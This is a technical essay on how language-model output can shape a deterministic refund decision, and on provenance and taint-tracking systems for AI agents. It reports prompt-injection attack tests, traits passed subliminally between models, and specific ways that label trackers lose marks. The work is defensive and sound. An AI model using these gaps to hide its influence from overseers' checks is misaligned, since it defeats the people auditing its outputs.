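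Rounding gives model output a smaller way to affect the decision. Computers usually store decimal fractions approximately, so the order of addition can affect a sum. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. With a limit of 0.6, the gate would refuse the first total and approve the second. A plan that reads the same rows in a different order could therefore change the decision when the true total is exactly at the limit. Storing amounts as whole cents prevents this.

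A model can influence a decision more easily through time-outs. Strain and colleagues report one query that took 5.12 seconds with the neural estimates and 623.11 seconds without them. If the gate refused any refund whose database query took more than 30 seconds, that difference would decide the outcome. This query is an extreme case, but across a standard set of 99 queries, the neural estimates still reduced total running time by 17 percent. Even a small change in running time can decide the outcome when a query already runs close to the time limit.

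Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can contain learned models too. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, added one to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The model decides when to inline a function, which means copying its body into the place that calls it. Existing code still does the copying and preserves the program's behavior. The model doesn't learn while the compiler runs, so the same source always gives the same program. LLVM's *Machine Learning* lists the current uses as register allocation, which decides what the processor keeps in its fastest storage, and inlining for size.

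A learned inlining decision can still affect the result if the program contains an error whose outcome the language does not define. For example, a C program that reads a variable before setting it may behave differently after inlining. For the refund gate, such an error could be in the Python interpreter that runs it, which an import check of the gate does not examine.

### Feedback through the world

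In the last route, the model's output affects the decision by changing what people or markets do. Suppose the shop's website uses a model to recommend clothes, and an update to the model makes it recommend sizes that fit badly. Customers start returning 7 percent of orders instead of 4 percent. The gate has a handwritten rule that lowers the standard limit to 100 whenever returns exceed 5 percent, so it refuses a refund of 150 that it would have approved a month earlier. The return rate is accurate, and the gate computes it from sales records that no model wrote.

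Sculley and colleagues call it a hidden feedback loop when two systems influence each other in this way, even if the systems have nothing else in common. In one of their examples, a bug in one investment company's stock-market model may change how another company's model bids and buys. The weekly job has a simpler loop. The limits affect which frauds succeed, those frauds appear in the next reports, and the model reads the reports before it sets new limits.

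No tool that inspects the shop's software can follow this whole route, because part of it depends on what customers do with the clothes they buy. Import checks miss it, and data lineage would trace the return rate only as far as the sales records. Whether the route counts again depends on the system's boundary. If the boundary included the whole economy, few decisions would qualify as free of model influence. For instance, a gate that converts refunds from euros to dollars relies on an exchange rate that trading models help to set. A team that claims no model influences its decisions would normally have to exclude this route, and should say so.

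### The six run-time routes

1. **Stored output:** the decision code, or a job that feeds it, reads predictions from a file, log, database or cache.
2. **Configuration:** model output sets a limit, threshold or other value that the code reads.
3. **Selection and omission:** a model filters, ranks or orders authentic records before the code reads them.
4. **Branching, absence and failure:** model output determines which task runs, whether a file exists or which fallback applies.
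5. **Learned components below the application:** a query planner or compiler affects a result that the query or language leaves open, or how long the result takes.
6. **Feedback through the world:** people or markets react to a model, and the code reads data about their reaction.

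## How does a model shape a decision before the system runs?

A model can influence the refund gate's decisions before the gate handles any requests. Someone may use the model to write the gate's rules, code or tests, or may read its advice and then write them by hand. Both are design-time routes, and the model's effect lasts until somebody changes the design, even if no model runs again.

### Rules and specifications

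Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product, shows the whole route. It decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, such as a refund system. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (3 March 2026) explains that the policies are kept outside the agent's code, and a gateway checks the agent's requests against them. Teams can write policies in Cedar, AWS's open-source authorization language, or in plain English that the service converts to Cedar.

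One of the examples in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* is a refund rule: "Allow user refund-agent to process refunds when the amount is less than $500." Without the parts that identify the user and the gateway, the Cedar version looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an LLM translates the rule into Cedar, and automated checks then look for errors such as unknown tools or impossible conditions. The policy engine then applies the rule without a model. If the rule permits refunds under $500 and the agent asks to refund $450, the engine compares the two numbers and permits the call. It refuses a request for $500 because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits.

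The translation matters most when the English is ambiguous. AWS warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C". Suppose the shop's manager writes that the agent may refund gold customers or orders under 30 days old and amounts under $200. A gold customer then asks for $450 on an old order. If the LLM translates the sentence as "(gold or recent) and under $200", the engine refuses the refund. If it translates it as "gold, or (recent and under $200)", the engine approves it. Both versions are valid Cedar, and the engine applies either one consistently.

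The engine would pass an import check in both cases, because the rule reaches it as stored text, as Lincoln's rule file does. AWS advises customers to treat the agent's LLM as an untrusted actor and keeps the rules outside the agent for that reason. But when a customer writes a policy in English, an LLM generates the rules.

AWS has since extended Cedar, which evaluates one request at a time, because agents act in sequences. In August 2026, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported on Dogwood, a language whose rules can also refer to the agent's earlier actions. Existing Cedar policies work in Dogwood unchanged.

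AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents an AI tool that turns a whole policy document into Dogwood rules. In its example, a bank wants to block a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The document doesn't specify whether failed or blocked attempts count towards the total, but the generated rule includes them because it adds up requests.

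That choice can change which actions a system allows. InfoQ retells an AWS case in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up requests denies the third, but a rule that adds up responses, meaning completed transfers, allows all three because none has finished when the engine checks. The two rules differ by one word. AWS considers counting requests safer for a cap, and that seems right, but in the bank's case the tool made the choice rather than the document's author.

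Some newer rules also let model output affect decisions at run time. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine records the events of each session and consults them on later requests, so a tool call that the agent's model chose earlier can change the decision on the next one. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* announced that policies could use results from Guardrails, its content-checking service. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* still describes enforcement as deterministic, but it also describes rules that depend on content-safety or prompt-attack scores, which Guardrails produces as the engine evaluates the request.

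One of the bank's generated rules rejects a dispute if Guardrails assigns a confidence score of at least 0.2 that the description contains a Social Security number. The bank's document gave no threshold, so the tool filled in a default. If a learned model computes the score, this rule combines design-time and run-time influence, much like the annotators in Microsoft's policy layer.

### Code

Models also write decision code directly. In October 2024, Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. Coding agents have since taken over far more of the work.

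Suppose the shop asks a model to write the refund gate and gives it the limits for standard and gold customers, but doesn't mention customers whose records have no tier. The model might write `limits[tier]` or `limits.get(tier, 500)`, which falls back to the gold limit. Both versions import only json, but a customer without a tier who asks for 300 gets an error from the first and the refund from the second.

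A model can also search for a program that nobody specified. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and builds on the best ones. One of the resulting programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres and, according to Google DeepMind, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

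The program is a short formula. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when c = m, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up processor and memory at the same rate. A machine with c = m = 0.5 scores −3. One with c = 0.8 and m = 0.2 scores −5.25, since the job would take most of its processor capacity and leave memory that few other jobs could use.

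Any engineer can check this arithmetic, and no model runs when a job arrives. Google DeepMind gave readability as one reason for choosing the formula over a neural network trained for the same task. Readability makes the rule easier to audit but doesn't change where it came from. If the search had settled on a different formula, some jobs would have gone to different machines. An import check of the scheduler would find nothing, because addition and division need no library.

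### Distilled decisions

A team can train a neural network, copy its decisions into something simpler, and delete the network. The usual way to copy a network's policy into a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions, goes back to VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER runs the current tree, records the situations it reaches, finds the action the network would choose in each, and fits a new tree to those actions. It repeats this several times and keeps the best tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama wanted a policy they could verify, and a small tree is much easier to analyse than a network. They proved that their tree never loses at a toy version of Pong.

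A single round is easy to do by hand. Suppose the shop uses a network to estimate how likely a refund request is to be fraudulent, and refuses any request that scores above 0.5. The team gives the network four requests.

| Amount | Age of account in days | Network's fraud score | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.20 | approve |
| 50 | 400 | 0.05 | approve |
| 150 | 10 | 0.81 | refuse |
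| 150 | 400 | 0.30 | approve |

Only the third request fails. A tree needs two questions to separate it from the others, one about the amount and one about the age. Programs that fit trees commonly place each threshold halfway between the values they have seen, here at 100 and 205. The tree then fits on one line:

```python
verdict = "refuse" if amount > 100 and account_days < 205 else "approve"
```

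The line reproduces all four verdicts without importing anything. If the network had scored the third request at 0.48, all four verdicts would have been "approve", and the tree would have approved everything. The network therefore influences every refusal the line produces, even after the team has deleted the network.

The tree also refuses a refund of 110 from an account that is 200 days old, although the network never scored such a request and might have approved it. The tree's decisions therefore depend on which cases the team has the network score, and VIPER's repeated rounds are meant to cover the cases the tree will have to decide. If the team limited the tree to one question, it would get at least one of the four rows wrong. VIPER gives more weight to cases where the network estimates that the worst action would do more harm, so the network also affects which mistakes the tree makes.

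A lookup table works the same way, with one stored verdict for each combination of inputs. Strictly speaking, the tree is a learned model, because a program fitted it to data. An import check cannot detect this, because the line looks like any other rule once somebody has pasted it into the gate.

### Tests, labels and evaluation data

Even when people write every line of the decision code, a model's output can still determine which version ships. For example, two programmers at the shop might propose standard limits of 100 and 200. The team tests both on three past requests, for 120, 150 and 180, and will ship the limit that makes fewer mistakes. Nobody has time to investigate the old requests, so a language model labels each one honest or fraudulent.

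The limit of 100 refuses all three requests, and the limit of 200 approves all three. If the model labels the requests for 150 and 180 as fraudulent, the limit of 100 makes one mistake and the limit of 200 makes two, so the team ships 100. If the model labels only the request for 180 as fraudulent, the counts reverse and the team ships 200. The model's label for the 150 request therefore determines whether future customers can get 150 back, even though a person wrote both limits.

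Tests can have the same effect. If a model writes a test that requires the gate to refuse customers without a tier, the build will fail for any version of the gate that treats them as standard customers. An import check of the gate doesn't cover the labels or the tests, because the gate doesn't load them. Extending the check to the test folder wouldn't help much, because a test written by a model is still ordinary code.

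Paying people to label data doesn't reliably keep model output out of the labels. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for synthetic text that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. In a later study they found that countermeasures reduced the practice but did not end it. These figures cover one kind of task and date from 2023, when models were far weaker, so they are a poor guide to the current rate. They do show that a dataset sold as human work may be partly model-derived without the buyer knowing.

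### Training data for another model

Model-written training data can affect a decision only if the decision code contains a trained component or was fitted using one, as the distilled tree was. The original refund gate has nothing to train. Suppose the shop replaces it with a classifier and, because it lacks real examples, has a language model write 10,000 refund requests labelled honest or fraudulent. The classifier will learn whatever pattern the model puts into the labels. If the model marks most requests from new customers as fraudulent, someone who reads the examples could notice.

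A language model can also pass traits to another model through training data in which a reader would not notice them. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never received the instruction about owls. After training, it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on their bad behaviour through numbers.

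Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. As *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. If so, the subject of the training data need not be related to the trait.

Gisler and colleagues tested this on ordinary prose. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model removed any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. A student trained on the result preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the sentences disparaged dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. On unrelated text, the difference was 11.1 points for eagles and less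 than 3 for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The experiment used one small model. The researchers inspected flagged paraphrases by hand but had no systematic human check of the rest, so slight differences in meaning may have remained.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from one method of training. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix W₀ and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

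W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices and α scales the correction. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In an open model called Qwen2.5-7B, Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats spread best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Lower and higher ranks did worse, and full fine-tuning removed the effect.

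Two replies have undermined the claim about LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a preference with full fine-tuning in a small model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison of ranks and found that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose.

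The amount of data explains most of the remaining disagreement. When Feng and colleagues trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, their rank-1 LoRA student named the cat 87 percent of the time, against 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce but is not its cause.

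Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the effect depends on the prompt, has held up better. One of their student models, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt used in its training. With no system prompt, it did so in 12.9 percent, close to the untrained model's 8.9 percent. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) trained a chain of ten models, each on numbers from the one before. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 55.6 percent in the first model to 21.1 percent in the tenth. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth never mentioned owls, although internal measurements still showed a shift in the owl direction.

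A test can miss an inherited trait by using the wrong prompt or by looking for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own.

The risk of transfer is greatest if the shop fine-tunes a copy of the language model that wrote its examples. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting parameters and even different architectures, but it was usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. For a small classifier built with a library such as XGBoost, biased labels are probably the larger worry. Most of the experiments tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so they don't measure how much a refund decision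 would shift.

An import check with a complete list would at least find the library that runs the classifier, but it would not show whether the training examples came from the shop's records or from a language model.

### People who read model output

When a manager reads a model's report on refund fraud and then writes a stricter rule, nobody can observe what rule the manager would have written without the report. An experiment can still measure the average effect of such advice by giving different advice to randomly chosen groups.

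In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. With no recommendations, or with ones that showed no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, people favoured the same group in up to 90 percent of their choices.

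The effect persists among experts. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already been trained to use AI. Each physician diagnosed written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in some of the recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for the group that received correct ones.

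Both studies measured decisions about individual cases. A manager who writes a rule may have more time to think, but the rule then applies to every later customer. The import graph includes neither the manager nor the report the manager read.

### The six design-time routes

1. **Rules and specifications:** a model translates or drafts the rules that a deterministic engine applies.
2. **Code:** a model writes the decision code, or a search that uses a model finds it.
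3. **Distilled decisions:** a tree or table reproduces the verdicts of a network that no longer runs.
4. **Tests, labels and evaluation data:** model output determines which version ships.
5. **Training data:** a trained component in the decision code, or one used to fit it, learned from model output.
6. **People:** someone reads model output before making a decision or writing a rule.

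## Can taint tracking follow model output through files?

Many routes from a model to the refund gate run through stored data, which an import check does not examine. Taint tracking marks values from a chosen source, marks whatever the program computes from them, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a chosen sink. Security engineers commonly use it to find out whether untrusted input can end up in a database command. To test the claim that no model-derived data enters the decision, the shop would choose the model's reply as the source and the line of code where the gate approves or refuses a refund as the sink.

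### Following the mark to the file

Without its error handling, the weekly job has four lines:

```python
reply = ask_model(fraud_reports)   # '{"standard": 200, "gold": 500}'
limits = json.loads(reply)
with open("limits.json", "w") as file:
    json.dump(limits, file)
```

A tracker inside the job marks `reply` on the first line. The second line computes both limits from `reply`, so the tracker marks them too. The last line converts the limits back to text and writes them to disk. Tracking stops there because the marks existed only in the job's memory, and the file contains only two names and two numbers.

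The gate starts later, as a separate program with its own tracker. It reads 200 from the file, compares a request for 150 with that number and approves the request. The tracker raises no alarm because no marked value has reached the sink.

The shop could declare limits.json as a source for the gate's tracker. This works for any file that somebody already knows a model writes. It would not help with the customer tiers that another team's job derives from fraud scores, because the refund team may not know the scores exist.

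### Explicit and implicit flows

Even with limits.json declared as a source, a simple tracker can miss the flow on the gate's last line. The tracker marks the limit, but the verdict is one of two words that a programmer typed into the gate, and the limit only determines which word the gate returns.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, call a flow explicit if pieces of the source data appear in the result, possibly reworded. They call it implicit if the data controls the decision to produce the result but does not appear in it. Their subject is AI agents, but ordinary programs have both kinds of flow. A different version of the weekly job has an implicit one:

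```python
risk = ask_model(fraud_reports)    # "high" or "low"
limit = 200
if risk == "high":
    limit = 100
save(limit)
```

The model's answer determines the limit, but a tracker that follows only explicit flows reports nothing, because the program never copies `risk` into `limit` or computes `limit` from `risk`. Both possible limits are constants in the source code.

One fix is to mark everything the program writes inside a branch whose condition is marked. If the model outputs "high", the tracker marks the limit on the fourth line. But if the model outputs "low", the program skips that line, so the limit stays at 200 and unmarked, even though "high" would have changed it. To catch this case, the tracker has to examine the branch that did not run and mark everything that branch could have written.

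A tracker that follows every branch in this way soon marks too much. Suppose the job first checks the model's reply and stops if it is empty. Everything the job writes after that depends on the reply containing some text, so a strict tracker marks all of it. That includes a table of currencies copied from a manager's spreadsheet, even though the model could only prevent the copy and not change the table's entries.

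Like a dependency edge, a mark also shows only a possible influence, because it doesn't depend on the actual numbers. The tracker marks the verdict on a refund of 50 even if every limit the job may write would allow the refund.

### Marks that survive storage

A tracker can follow the model's reply into the gate only if it stores the mark along with the data. NeuroTaint, the tracker that Cai and colleagues built for AI agents, stores the mark in a metadata field beside each item that an agent saves to its long-term memory, and restores it when the agent retrieves the item. In one test case, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast and uses it days later in a report, and NeuroTaint connects the report to the forecast.

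*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) puts the mark inside a signed record. The record for each saved item lists the item's author, its trust level and the earlier items that went into it. A cryptographic signature covers the whole record, so changing the mark without the author's key invalidates the signature.

Both systems protect the memory of an agent. The refund gate reads an ordinary file, which is the case that FLOWSH handles.

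### FLOWSH: labels on ordinary files

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for AI agents. A shell runs whatever programs the agent asks for, and nobody can reliably predict what those programs will do. FLOWSH therefore monitors what each command takes in and controls what the command can change, rather than analysing the programs themselves.

Each command c has one label, which FLOWSH computes as

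label(c) = label(agent) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ labels of the files c opens ⊔ labels of the servers c contacts.

The operator ⊔ combines labels into one at least as restrictive as each of them. With only two labels, marked and unmarked, a single marked input is enough to mark the command.

To find the inputs, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file opened by the command or by any program it starts. The monitor identifies files by inode, the file system's internal record of a file, so a second name for the same file does not hide it. If the monitor loses a record, FLOWSH treats the command as if it could have read anything. Network traffic must go through a proxy, which adds a server's label before data from that server reaches the command.

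FLOWSH writes the command's file changes to a temporary layer on top of the real files. When the command ends, FLOWSH compares the command's final label with the policy for each changed file. If the policy allows every change, FLOWSH applies them all and stores the label in each file's extended attributes, which are metadata that Linux keeps with the file. Otherwise, the user approves or rejects all the changes together. FLOWSH cannot undo a network request, so the proxy checks each one before sending it.

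The labels that Kim and colleagues use record whether data is trusted and who may read it, but not whether a model wrote it. An agent starts with a trusted label by default and loses it only by taking in untrusted data. So if an agent wrote limits.json from trusted fraud reports, FLOWSH would label the file as trusted.

The shop could replace these labels, because FLOWSH accepts any set of labels that comes with rules for comparing and combining them. Suppose it defines two, "clean" and "model", and assigns "model" to its model provider's server. The refund example would then run as follows:

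1. The weekly job runs as a FLOWSH command. When it contacts the provider, its label changes from "clean" to "model".
2. The job writes limits.json, and FLOWSH stores "model" with the file.
3. Days later, the gate runs as another command and opens limits.json, so its label becomes "model" as well.
4. The gate tries to send an approval to the payment service. The proxy finds that the policy for that server requires "clean" and blocks the request.

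FLOWSH labels the gate's output whether the gate copies the limit, compares it with something or ignores it, so the if-statement that the simple tracker couldn't handle doesn't affect the label.

FLOWSH also labels file names, so if a fraud model creates an empty file for each suspicious customer, a gate that lists the folder picks up the label. But Kim and colleagues do not list checking whether a named file exists among the monitored operations, so a gate that only checks for one customer's file might remain "clean".

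#### Approvals and completed tasks

Kim and colleagues tested whether these labels are precise enough to work with. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol attempted 17 office tasks, such as planning a week around a calendar, and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, three times each under each defence. One defence, the "lax" sandbox, permits everything, so it provides no guarantees. Another, a naive tracker, treats the output of every command as untrusted and confidential. Each defence had to request approval for any action it could not guarantee to be safe, and a simulated approver always gave the right answer.

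| Defence | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Naive tracker | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, FLOWSH cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on the office tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, but the agent's completion rate fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points. The comparison with the naive tracker shows the effect of over-marking more clearly. On Terminal-Bench, the naive tracker completed as many tasks as FLOWSH but made more than 20 times as many requests, because it assumed the worst about every command instead of checking what the command had read.

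The factor of 22.5 is partly due to the test conditions. Kim and colleagues labelled the Terminal-Bench files as trusted and public at the start, so most commands were unlikely to break a rule. On the office tasks, FLOWSH needed no approvals when a task involved only trusted data or only public data, but it needed about 2.5 per completed task when untrusted and confidential data were combined. When nobody was available to give approvals, the agent completed 6 of 27 runs in that mixed group, down from 21.

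In the attack tests, the attacker could dictate the model's output as soon as the attacker's text reached the model. With no approver, all 51 attacks succeeded under the lax sandbox and none of 40 succeeded under FLOWSH. This is good evidence that FLOWSH catches the flows in those attacks, which tried to overwrite protected files or send out private data. The tests did not include a file of plausible numbers like limits.json.

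#### Limits of the design

FLOWSH uses one label for a whole command, so it can mark a file that no marked data affected. It checks file changes only when the command ends and uses the command's final label, so it marks even files the command wrote before opening anything marked. Kim and colleagues suggest recording the order of reads and writes to reduce these false alarms.

Each server also gets a single label. The shop's customer database holds addresses that customers typed and tiers that a job derived from a model's scores. If the shop labels the database "model", every verdict that uses it is marked, even one that uses only addresses, but if the label is "clean", the tiers reach the gate unmarked.

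FLOWSH ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, so the gate could not run continuously as a web service and would have to start again for each refund. In the speed tests, FLOWSH took between 412 and 982 milliseconds per command, while the lax sandbox took 61 to 78. That delay may be tolerable for refunds, but Microsoft's agent toolkit uses rules partly because they take less than a millisecond.

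The approval figures are for a hypothetical approver who never makes a mistake. No one has yet tested whether FLOWSH's information about a command's effects helps real people decide correctly, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

The labels also depend on the file staying within the system. FLOWSH trusts programs outside its sandbox, and they can alter or remove labels. Git does not store extended attributes, so if the shop commits limits.json to a repository and installs the gate from there, the new copy has no label. FLOWSH then applies the shop's chosen default. If the default is "clean", the model's limits go undetected. If it is "model", every old file is marked as model output until somebody relabels it.

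### How much to mark at once

A tracker can apply marks more broadly than FLOWSH, to everything in an agent's session, or more narrowly, to single items. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating-system layer for agents, describes this choice. Suppose a session contains a user's preference, a confidential email and an untrusted excerpt from a website. Under session-level marking, everything the agent saves from the session, including the preference, is marked both confidential and untrusted. Zou and colleagues call session-level marking sound but unusable.

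AgentKernel would label each saved item separately. It divides the conversation into segments, works out which segments support the item, and looks for the least restrictive label that covers them, so the preference would stay trusted. But an attacker who blurs the boundary between two segments can cause AgentKernel to choose too lenient a label. Zou and colleagues accept that risk and rely on separate limits on what each tool may do. They base their case on the design rather than on measurements.

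Ouyang and Hou compared two kinds of rule on 13 scripted legitimate actions, such as paying a bill, in which the agent's context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule that blocks every action if anything in the context is marked untrusted inevitably allowed none of them, since every context contained something untrusted. Rules for single parameters, such as requiring a payment's recipient to come from a trusted bill, allowed 9 of the 13 and still blocked the attacker's value every time. Some of the 9 went through only because the system replaced the attacker's value with a trusted one.

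Narrower marking can also lose marks. MemLineage can use a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each earlier item influenced a new one. It passes on the mark only if the score exceeds a threshold. In one scripted test, an agent repeatedly rewrites an untrusted note and the score falls by 30 percent each time:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the mark remains through four rewrites and disappears at the fifth, after which MemLineage treats the note as trusted. The mark also disappears if the agent saves a new item without recording the one it came from. A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action based on an item with no recorded origin, but it would also block an instruction the user had saved directly.

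In the shop's case, the weekly job might summarise the fraud reports, summarise those summaries, and then set a limit. A low score at any step would make it look as if no model had influenced the limit.

NeuroTaint works backwards from an agent's sensitive action, such as sending an email, and searches the log for marked sources that could have led to it. It compares the wording and meaning of those sources with the content of the action. If nothing matches, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way if the source had contained something neutral.

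Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a flow from source to action. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921. It found 37 of the 40 implicit flows. Ten of the 13 misses came mainly from text the agent had reworded repeatedly or stored and retrieved later. The exact rates may not carry over to current agents, because the design of each scenario determined the correct answers and the agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly weak model by late 2026.

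For the refund gate, NeuroTaint would depend on its query to the language model, because the word "approve" has nothing in common with the number 200. The evidence that no model influenced the verdict would then be another model's prediction. NeuroTaint also audits the log only after the run, when the shop may already have paid the refund.

FLOWSH and session-level marking do not predict which inputs influenced an output. They can therefore be sound for the inputs they monitor, but they also produce many needless marks. MemLineage's scores and NeuroTaint's comparisons remove many such marks, but each wrong estimate can hide a real flow.

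### Why code analysers skip a model's reply

Many teams already use tools that track taint by reading source code without running it. Three well-known ones, CodeQL, Semgrep and FlowDroid, do not treat a language-model service's reply as a source of taint, according to *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, March 2026).

To follow data through a call to an outside function, taint-tracking tools need a summary of how the function's output depends on its input. A function that joins two pieces of text returns both, so a taint mark on either one carries over to the output. No fixed summary works for a language model, because the same input can be copied, translated, condensed into a number or left out of the output, depending on the rest of the prompt.

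A team can itself add model calls to the list of sources. Xu and colleagues warn that treating every reply as tainted produces a great many false alarms. To study how often text that an attacker puts into a prompt survives in the reply, they reconstructed model calls from 4,154 Python files, generated replies, and compared each reply with the inputs to its prompt. They sorted the resulting 9,083 pairs of input and reply into 24 categories. In some, the model copies the input word for word. In others, it reduces the input to a signal, such as turning a product review into the score "4", or leaves no trace of it.

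They then used the categories, followed by a check with a language model, to predict whether an input would carry through the call. On 353 expert-labelled pairs, the method achieved an F1 score of 0.923, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Four categories accounted for nearly all the inputs that did not carry through, so a tool could discard many false alarms by recognising those four.

That filter would be a mistake for the refund gate, because the shop needs to know which data came from the model. The weekly job's prompt might include a customer's comment that the model ignores. A tool looking for attacks would be right to drop the comment's mark, but the limit in the reply still came from the model. The shop should therefore treat the model as the source and mark every reply. A filter meant for prompt attacks could remove some of those marks.

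Even with the model's reply declared as a source, a code analyser can track it only as far as limits.json. To track it into the gate, the analyser needs a rule connecting the line that writes the file to the line that reads it.

### What an unmarked decision shows

If the gate's verdict carries no mark, the tracker found no flow of the kinds it follows from a declared source within the system it monitors. An undeclared fraud classifier can therefore influence the verdict without leaving a mark. So can the five-line version of the weekly job, if the tracker ignores implicit flows. If a manager reads the model's report on a screen and types 100 into limits.json, the report's mark does not carry over to the 100.

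With the shop's own labels, an unmarked verdict from FLOWSH is still stronger evidence than a passing import check, because FLOWSH takes the contents of limits.json into account. It would label a verdict differently if a manager rather than a model had set the limits.

FLOWSH can also detect one of the design-time routes. Python opens gate.py to run the gate, so the gate's source code is one of the command's inputs. If a coding agent wrote that file in a session labelled "model", every verdict also gets that label, even when a manager sets the limits.

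Applied consistently, the same rule also covers the Python interpreter and every library the gate uses. Kim and colleagues label package repositories as trusted in their tests, which is reasonable when the aim is to stop attackers. But coding agents now write so much software that a team trying to mark everything model-derived would have to label those repositories "model", and would soon have few unmarked programs left. The team therefore has to choose where to stop marking, and an auditor has to know that choice to interpret an unmarked verdict.

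## What does information-flow control prove, and under what assumptions?

Information-flow control uses rules on data labels to forbid flows from one class of data to another. If a program obeys the rules, a theorem can cover all of its runs, including those in which the model produces an output nobody has seen yet, whereas a taint tracker covers only the runs it monitored. For the refund gate, this would prove the noninterference formula, f(s, u) = f(s, u′).

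### The flow rule

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) arranges labels in a lattice. The labels are ordered by ⊑, read as "may flow to", and any two labels have a join, ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. When labels protect secrets, public data may flow to secret places, but secret data may not flow to public ones. Also in the 1970s, Kenneth Biba applied the same kind of order to integrity, where the aim is to keep bad data from corrupting good data. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) gives the simplest integrity lattice, in which trusted data may flow to untrusted places but not the reverse.

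The shop can replace those two labels with its own:

model-free ⊑ model-derived.

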